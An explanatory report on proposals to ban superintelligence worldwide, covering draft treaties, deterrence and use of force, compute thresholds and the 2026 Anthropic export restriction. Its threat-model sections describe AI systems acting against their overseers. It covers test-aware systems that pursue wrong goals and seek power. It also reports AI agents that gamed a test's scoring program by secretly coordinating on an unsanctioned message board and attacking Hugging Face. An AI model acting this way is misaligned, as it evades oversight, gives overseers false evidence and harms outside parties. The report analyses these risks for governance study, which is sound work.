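# Enforcing a Global Ban on Superintelligence: American Diplomacy, Deterrence and the Use of Force

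## What a ban on superintelligence would mean and who proposes one

A ban on superintelligence would prohibit building, anywhere in the world, artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its advocates expect such a system to escape its makers' control, and many of them expect human extinction to follow. They want states to treat any attempt to build one as a danger to themselves, much as states treat the spread of nuclear weapons. No such ban exists as of late 2026. The idea appears in draft treaties, a petition, a bestselling book and much writing on strategy, most of it published since 2023.

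### What the ban would forbid

Definitions of superintelligence vary slightly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines it as AI that exceeds human-level performance "in most or all domains". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody can check a real system against either definition, because no superintelligence exists yet, so both drafts would also restrict AI that falls well short of it. Miotti would forbid artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before AI can automate AI research, because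 they fear that AI systems could then build better AI systems and reach superhuman ability within months or a few years.

Writers on the subject use the word "rogue" in two ways. A rogue project is an attempt by a state or company to build superintelligence in defiance of a ban. A rogue AI is a system that its developers can no longer correct or stop. Researchers call this loss of control.

A ban can be enforced only against the projects trying to build superintelligence, because threats work on people. A president or a company's board can decide to stop when threatened with sanctions or an airstrike. An AI beyond human control would have no economy to sanction or government to persuade, and its developers could no longer make it comply. Enforcement therefore has to succeed before the system exists. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues in the Future of Life Institute interview *Why Building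 Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) that humanity gets no second try.

Scher and colleagues add a practical reason for acting early. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must police its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more invasive controls. The field also has no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, so they prefer a low limit to one that comes too late. With a low limit, the ban would also stop much work that might have proved harmless.

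### How developers build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems of the day. Engineers build such a system by training a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than by programming its behaviour line by line. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. In a training run, computers feed the network vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is a separate step called inference.

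Researchers usually measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, sustains very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, so a run of that size would take a thousand H100s about four months. The largest runs need many thousands of chips. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, around $500,000 for sixteen H100s, a thousand would cost about $31 million, excluding the building and electricity.

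Compute and algorithms drive AI progress. Algorithms are the methods developers use to turn a given amount of compute into a more capable model. Improving them takes skilled people, and Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills.

A ban is conceivable mainly because AI hardware is hard to make and hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on a single company. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The data centres that house the chips are also conspicuous. Andrea Miotti, now of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that they draw about as much power as small cities, and that the Federation of American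 Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates on freely available satellite images. Ownership is concentrated too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that the United States and China together hold about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI.

Algorithms leave no such trace, and improvements in them weaken the case for hardware controls each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a model that takes a cluster of 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 chips in five years. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold on its own. Leahy and Alfour write in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*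 that training a model equal to GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, once cost perhaps $43,000 and now costs about $73. Part of that saving comes from faster and cheaper chips rather than better algorithms, but cheaper chips do not help an inspector either. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as hardware, though they concede that limits on research are normally a bad idea.

### Threats, promises and attacks

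Debates about a ban borrow the terms deterrence, compellence and assurance from strategists. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a penalty that outweighs its benefit, as a speed camera does with the threat of a fine. Compellence means using a threat to make someone stop or undo something they are already doing. In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove missiles it had already installed there. Assurance is a promise not to punish a state that complies. President Kennedy pledged that the United States would not invade Cuba once the missiles were gone.

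A ban would require deterrence, compellence and assurance at once. Deterrence might be enough for a country with no frontier programme, but the leading developers have already started. Leahy and Alfour list OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Alibaba among the companies that openly pursue superintelligence. Stopping them would require compellence, or ordinary law where a government is dealing with companies on its own soil. Assurance matters because a rival may suspect that the ban is a trick to keep the current ranking of countries in place. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses international relations theory to identify ways a state, chiefly the United States, could show others that it is holding back.

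A pre-emptive attack responds to an imminent danger. Israel justified its destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967 this way. A preventive attack responds to a danger expected later, as when the United States struck Iran in June 2025 to disrupt its ability to make nuclear weapons. Bombing a half-built data centre would be preventive. Bombing one in the last days of a dangerous training run would be closer to pre-emption, but if nobody could tell which run was the dangerous one, the attacker would struggle to show which kind of attack it had carried out.

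### From a magazine article to a draft treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, brought the idea to a wide audience in March 2023 with *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, an article in TIME. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause, but Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted states to track every graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used for AI.

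The proposal has been associated with Yudkowsky's wording on force ever since. If intelligence shows a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, he wrote, states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that diplomacy should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. Vice covered the article under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. The headline fairly summarises how Yudkowsky ranks the two outcomes but misleads about his policy, because his article proposes air raids on data centres and treats nuclear war as a risk to bear, never as a means of enforcement. In the same passage, he also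 calls for multinational agreements and says that if the policy starts in the United States, China must be able to see that Washington is not seeking an advantage.

Miotti's draft treaty followed in November 2023, in much milder language. Its parties would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council and negotiate in good faith to create an agency to enforce the rest of the treaty.

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposed a different approach, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, rival states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

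Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the treaty in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement is more careful about force than the TIME article was. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that the major powers should make very clear in advance that they will treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival. Military action "may be required" only if a state goes ahead anyway, and the strike on Iran is cited as a precedent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have parties assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent development in states that never signed.

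The broadest show of support for a ban came on 22 October 2025 with the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports lifting the ban. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Signatories include Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

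Those who signed do not necessarily support enforcing a ban by threat. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how, and one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In the accompanying American poll, 64 per cent of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure seems to rest on the 5 per cent who favoured unregulated AI development, which is a different question.

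On 18 November 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published Scher and colleagues' draft of a ban, the most detailed so far. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training, monitor chips, and apply pressure that starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

### Three proposals that are easy to confuse

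The proposals differ in who may build superintelligence and in who has agreed to what. Readers tend to conflate them because they all discuss stopping superintelligence and some discuss using force.

Yudkowsky and Soares, Scher and colleagues, and ControlAI propose **a treaty enforced by a coalition**. Its members would first ban themselves from building superintelligence and accept monitoring, then act together against anyone who defies the ban. Leahy and Alfour propose that the provisions take effect only once a critical mass of states has joined, so that no country gives up superintelligence alone. They also hold that states have a right of self-defence against countries that pursue it.

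**Mutual sabotage without a treaty.** Under MAIM, states have no agreement to hold back. Each does so because it expects its rivals to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats this as a separate scenario from a coordinated halt. It rates the risk of war as high under MAIM and low under a halt. It also doubts that MAIM would be stable, since rivals must be able to see and damage each other's projects. The ratings are the judgement of two authors who favour the halt, but MAIM would depend on visibility whatever their preference.

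**A ban imposed by the United States alone.** The United States would ban superintelligence for everyone, including itself, and use its own power to make other countries comply, without China's agreement. Few people, if any, seem to defend this, but several positions come close to it.

Leahy and Alfour think it is good for any country to outlaw superintelligence at home without waiting for others, but such a law binds only that country's own developers. They oppose an American ban on new data centres as unilateral disarmament. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) warns that a government that restrains only itself is exposed to progress abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused and nothing held back other countries, the Chinese company closest behind might catch up in around six months.

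A second related proposal would, unlike a ban, let one state have superintelligence. Barnett and Scher call it the US National Project and trace it to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The American government would race to build very advanced AI and then use its lead to control development everywhere else. Hendrycks, describing a "Manhattan Project" of this kind to Lawfare, said that the United States would then "get to tell all the other countries what to do". He doubts the plan because the American lead over China has become too small to rely on. Barnett and Scher reject it as far too dangerous.

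The closest proposal is a forum essay, *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, which calls for the United States to lead a global moratorium by committing itself first. The essay says a nuclear threat would probably have to back the moratorium, and that China, facing a choice between a peaceful moratorium and nuclear war, "would certainly join". It still envisages a treaty between the two countries that grows into a global accord, with the threat used to get China to agree and then to enforce the treaty. The essay also includes an American ultimatum to China, but only in an imagined future where China is ahead, to show American readers how their own race might look from Beijing.

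The lack of defenders is easy to explain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States controls key chokepoints in the chip supply chain, which gives Washington leverage over most countries. China is harder to coerce because it already has frontier developers, makes its own chips, though inferior ones, and could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

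## The case for treating superintelligence as a threat to national security

Governments keep their strongest measures, from sanctions to airstrikes, for threats to national survival. Anyone who wants them to enforce a ban on superintelligence therefore has to show that a project in one country endangers the others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that it does, whether or not the builder manages to control what it builds. Their reasoning has five steps:

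1. A state or company could build superintelligence in the foreseeable future.
2. If the builder loses control of it, every state is in danger, including the builder's own.
3. If the builder keeps control, it becomes so powerful that its rivals are at its mercy.
4. States try to prevent threats to their survival.
5. Every rival therefore has reason to stop the project, whichever outcome it expects.

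A government that accepts this reasoning does not have to decide whether anyone can control superintelligence. To use invented numbers, it might see a 60 per cent chance of being destroyed if a rival builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, and a 30 per cent chance of being subjugated if the rival keeps control. The overall danger is then between 30 and 60 per cent, however likely the rival is to lose control. Greater trust in the rival's engineers lowers the estimated risk of destruction but raises that of subjugation.

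Yudkowsky and Soares base their case only on the danger of losing control. They expect any superintelligence built with present methods to escape its makers' control, so they consider an American project as much a threat to Americans as a Chinese one. Hendrycks and his co-authors also cite the danger of a rival's superweapon. This gives them a larger audience, because a general who dismisses the risk of runaway AI may still fear such a weapon.

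Fear of a rival's dominance only partly supports a global ban, however, because it gives a government reason to stop other countries' projects but not its own. A government that expected to keep control of a superintelligence would want to build it first and forbid it to everyone else.

### Would the builder lose control?

In reinforcement learning, a common training method, developers reward an AI system for behaviour they want, and it learns whatever earns the reward. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why this could go wrong. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Frontier systems can also often tell when someone is testing them, so good test results are weaker evidence than they seem. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more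 resources and is not switched off, so one with the wrong goal might seek power without any hostility to people.

Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have since shifted to much earlier dates. Forty per cent of the researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with today's techniques. At the other end, the political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully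 define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

No survey can settle this, because building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. But even a modest probability is enough to justify some action on national security grounds, since governments prepare for wars and epidemics that they consider unlikely. The size of the estimate matters far more when governments consider using force. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 95 per cent might accept a much greater danger of war to avoid it than someone who puts it at 5 per cent.

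In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's report and OpenAI's own as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

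The agents attacked an outside company without being told to, and they cooperated on a scale that their developer, OpenAI, had not planned for. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A developer cannot stop a system that it does not know is misbehaving. However, OpenAI was able to act against the agents once it knew, so it had not fully lost control. METR's account also does not suggest that the agents wanted power or survival for their own sake. The incident makes it more plausible that a superintelligence would escape human control, but it does not show that people would be unable to regain it.

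### Could a short lead become lasting dominance?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It would have to produce a leap in military power, because rivals could keep pace with gradual gains. It would also have to enable the owner to overcome nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a much weaker state could still threaten to destroy the owner's cities.

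Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. It might find the submarines and mobile launchers that a state relies on for retaliation, or enable a missile defence that stops whatever weapons survive a first strike. Fearon doubts this, arguing that states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can test either claim. The standard for undermining deterrence is very high, because a nuclear power would need to lose nearly all its weapons before an attacker could feel safe.

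A lead of a few months could matter if AI greatly accelerates research. More than half the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Scher and colleagues think the United States leads China by six months. If progress were ten times faster, that lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

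However, five years' worth of inventions would not immediately give a state five years' worth of new weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research suggesting that armies take a long time to turn general-purpose technologies into military strength. A state still has to build drones or interceptors in large numbers, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

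Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the leader could get far enough ahead. They imagine AI progress as a ladder of capability levels, on which a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but gain little over one at level 29. Followers can also catch up by training their own models on the leader's outputs (distillation) or by stealing the model itself. Experts generally rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 means that a company could keep out the best-resourced state hackers. But if each system finds better algorithms for its successor, the leader could pull away faster than others could copy it. The argument from dominance depends heavily on whether those gains would compound or diminish, which is an open question.

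A rival may act without being certain that it would lose its independence. Katzke and Futerman point out that American advocates of a race have given China reason to worry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal.

Still, a frightened rival could steal the technology instead of stopping the project. A successful theft would protect the rival from domination, but it would also give a second government a system it might fail to control. The dangers of domination and loss of control can therefore call for opposite responses, and the five-step argument obscures this.

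### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

Supporters of a ban and supporters of deterrence both draw heavily on nuclear history. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the nuclear comparison to more familiar comparisons with electricity or the printing press because those leave out the possibility of mass destruction. But superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect enforcement.

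| | Nuclear weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Who an accident harms | Mainly people nearby, though fallout crosses borders | Possibly everyone |
| Civilian value | A warhead has none, but reactors use related technology | Very high if the builder keeps control |
| Visibility | Other states can count missiles and detect tests | Data centres are visible, but the abilities of the models inside are not |
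| Ownership | Governments | So far, mostly private companies pursue it |
| Effect of possession | Deters attack, and several states can hold weapons at once | Might let the first owner disarm the rest |

Superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons in whom an accident would harm, and this difference favours a ban. During the Cold War, an accidental detonation in Russia would have been chiefly a Russian disaster, although it might have started a war. A superintelligence that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would be no less dangerous to Americans than one that escaped from an American laboratory, so each government has a direct interest in the other's caution. There is a small precedent for acting on such an interest. According to Rendall and colleagues, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of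 nuclear weapons.

Nuclear physicists faced a danger of this kind before the first atomic test, when some wondered whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton's view that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk. The physicists could calculate that the atmosphere would not burn, but AI developers have no comparable calculation for superintelligence.

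The potential civilian value of superintelligence makes a ban harder to sustain. Warheads have no civilian use, but a controllable superintelligence might cure diseases, and ordinary businesses also use the chips that would train one. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from commercial AI and would play little part in the wider economy, the conditions under which states have verified arms agreements before. That seems doubtful while companies use the same staff and equipment to develop their commercial products and their most advanced systems.

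To prevent superintelligence, governments would have to control private companies. The American government ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and consumed 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP. Today companies choose the research, own the models and lobby against limits on them. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 projects aimed at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most had little chance of reaching the frontier, but as the cost of training falls, governments would have to monitor all of them.

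The greatest difference from nuclear weapons is that rivals might be unable to deter whoever builds superintelligence first. A second nuclear power can deter the first, but if superintelligence gave its owner complete dominance, rivals would have to act before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman observe that if deterrence did survive, the advantage would not be decisive. Governments would then have less reason to attack a project for fear of domination, though they would still have reason to fear an accident.

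### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

The international relations scholars Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed securitization theory to explain how a danger becomes a security issue. Someone, usually a person in authority, presents an issue as a threat to the existence of something valued. If the right audience agrees, leaders can take measures that would otherwise seem excessive, such as suspending ordinary rules or using force. Because this process depends on persuasion, an imaginary danger may become a security issue, while a real one may never do so, however serious it is.

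The thing in danger is usually a nation, but it can be something larger. Buzan and Wæver call the process macrosecuritization when leaders try to unite many countries against a common threat. Yudkowsky tried to do this in his TIME article, with humanity as the thing to protect. He held no office, and the governments he addressed did not adopt his plan.

In *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears studied why great powers fail to treat threats to humanity as security threats. As the title suggests, he looks to their rivalry for an explanation. Sears regards their behaviour as a puzzle for realism, the theory that states care above all about their own survival, since a threat to humanity is also a threat to every state.

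Katzke and Futerman accept the observation but show that a state could rationally take the risk anyway. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. Suppose it also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because that carries the lower risk.

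The calculation is different for humanity as a whole. If a Chinese project carried the same 10 per cent risk of losing control, American restraint would leave a 2 per cent chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence, which is a tenth of the 20 per cent chance that China builds one. Building first would raise that to 10 per cent. It would halve the danger to the United States, as the American government sees it, but make the danger to humanity five times greater. Leaders who fully understand the risk of extinction can therefore still justify a race on grounds of national security.

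Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of superintelligence rather than fall behind. They see a precedent in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red."

American officials and government advisers are already encouraging such a race. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan, and President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Companies use the same language to advance their own interests. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI argued that regulating its use of copyrighted material would damage America's chances against China.

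It is much less clear that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of it in Beijing's public statements or actions, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race was created almost entirely by people linked to the United States. They also note that Washington has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a race. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme. But if China is not racing now, American talk of winning could persuade it to start.

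### Does the race defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue from national self-interest that a race to superintelligence is a bad idea. They accept that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that states care about their own survival, but argue that these assumptions are reasons not to race. Rivals who expect to lose might attack before the project is finished. A system able to defeat every army would be extremely dangerous to its own makers if it escaped their control. Even a system fully under control could give a few officials or executives enough power to overthrow the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

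They conclude that rival states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

Advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent that view by giving a lone racer 4 and its rival 0, with 3 each if both hold back. They first set the payoff for a mutual race at 2 each, then cut it to 1 to reflect the dangers they describe. Racing is still the better choice, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. That changes only if winning alone is worse than mutual restraint, so governments have to believe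 that winning is dangerous, and not only the race itself.

One argument for racing to build superintelligence is that the country in the lead has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the United States could use part of its lead to work on making AI safe. He has a point if the lead is long and the government wants to use it that way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government wants to, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share its makers' aims.

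Racing also gives safety researchers less time to work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much of this research consists of testing for danger, and a warning is of little use if competition makes it impossible for developers to stop.

Supporters of the security framing can reply that states act only on threats to themselves, so an appeal to humanity will not move them. The record that Sears describes gives this reply some support. But not every warning about American survival supports a ban that binds the United States. A warning that China may build superintelligence first gives a president reason to hurry, while such a ban is supported by the warning that an American laboratory may lose control of a superintelligence, which gives a president reason to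 stop that laboratory and everyone else.

### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the American government applied a security argument to AI models themselves. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 had hacking abilities that worried Anthropic, which had limited its release. Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, had been publicly available for three days. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

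US officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use Anthropic's models (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Their alarm began when a researcher at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the report to officials (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. An unnamed senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

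Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June. On 30 June the department lifted all the controls after Anthropic added further safeguards, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) also reported the decision. OpenAI had delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

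The order's legal basis was shaky. Lutnick relied partly on a 2018 power to control emerging technologies. According to an export control expert, the Commerce Department had never used that power before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) explains that the department had long advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

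In Buzan and Wæver's terms, this was a successful securitization, at least for eighteen days. A cabinet member named a threat to the nation and invoked an untried power, and the company disagreed but complied the same day. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the move Washington's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

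But Lutnick was protecting the United States from foreign users of American AI. His order did not stop Anthropic from training a more powerful model, and published accounts of the order do not mention loss of control. When the dispute ended, Anthropic gave designated government partners expanded early access to both models. A government determined to win a race could have done all of this. To enforce a ban, it would have to use the same powers to restrict the training of new models, including any its own agencies wanted.

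## What would count as a breach, and whether it could be detected

Nobody can test a system for superintelligence, so a workable ban would have to limit something measurable, such as the size of a training run or the number of chips in a building. Foreign governments would also have to be able to check those measurements, since neither the United States nor China would trust the other's own reports.

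### The limits in the MIRI draft

The first article of the draft by Scher and colleagues forbids superintelligence, which it defines for legal purposes as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so under the draft anyone who trains AI beyond its limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An accuser would have to prove only how much computing a developer had done, not what it intended.

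| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the ban | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

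An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a unit that lets inspectors compare different makes of chip. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft likens sixteen of them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so few private owners would break the rule by accident. Anyone who kept to the chip limit would also be very slow to break the training limit, because sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

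The ceiling is lower than the amount of compute companies have already used to train models. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and according to MIRI about thirty models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for caution because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit the abilities themselves, if anyone could predict them. They also point out that states have accepted limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

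The number of operations used to train a model is a crude measure of how dangerous it is. The draft allows exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medicine and safety testing, because a large model that only steers cars, for example, may be harmless. But the ceiling would not stop a small model that turned out to be dangerous. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many, which no government could recall. The draft can only limit further training of these existing models. It does not cover techniques that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompting, though officials would test for them.

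### Other places to draw the line

Leahy and Alfour would ban superintelligence itself and only regulate and monitor its "precursors", meaning all the tools, equipment and techniques critical to building it. They make the distinction because today's chips and AI systems also have military, scientific and commercial uses that no country would readily give up. They suggest penalties for countries that build data centres above a certain size, automate too much of their economies, or connect general-purpose AI to military command. They do not specify the limits on data centre size or automation.

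This would ban fewer useful technologies than the MIRI draft does. But in practice inspectors would enforce the rules on precursors, and negotiators would still have to set numerical limits for those. The disagreement with MIRI is mostly about how low the limits should be.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) draws the line at intelligence recursion, which it defines as fully autonomous AI research and development. It argues that if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation by themselves, other states would clearly be justified in disrupting the work. Recursion describes the danger better than a count of operations does, because it is the process most likely to put one country far ahead of the rest or make it lose control of its own systems. Drawing the line there would also leave ordinary frontier development unrestricted until it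 came close to recursion.

A breach would be hard to define because companies would approach recursion gradually. Leahy and Alfour report that developers already use AI for a majority of software tasks. A laboratory could have AI systems propose, run and interpret every experiment while a manager approves each batch with a click. The manager's involvement might keep the work outside a strict definition of "fully autonomous" without making it any safer.

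Recursion would also be harder to observe than a large training run. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. AI systems that design their successors spend much of their time on inference, as do systems that answer customers' questions, so the two might look alike from outside the data center.

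David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, also objects that recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the interval at months to years. They add that if a line drawn at recursion proves too late, states could use the same transparency measures to enforce an earlier one. That is a sensible fallback, but it would bring their proposal much closer to MIRI's approach, because it would limit activities that are not yet dangerous in themselves.

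### How better algorithms wear down a limit

As algorithms improve, a fixed limit on computing permits more capable models every year. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, the model takes 10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ FLOP. It fits under the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP once *r*ᵗ reaches 100, or when *t* = log 100 ÷ log *r*.

That takes about 4.2 years if the requirement falls threefold a year and about 2.6 years if it falls sixfold. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, a level that GPT-4 was the first to pass, would fit under the ceiling in 2.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate.

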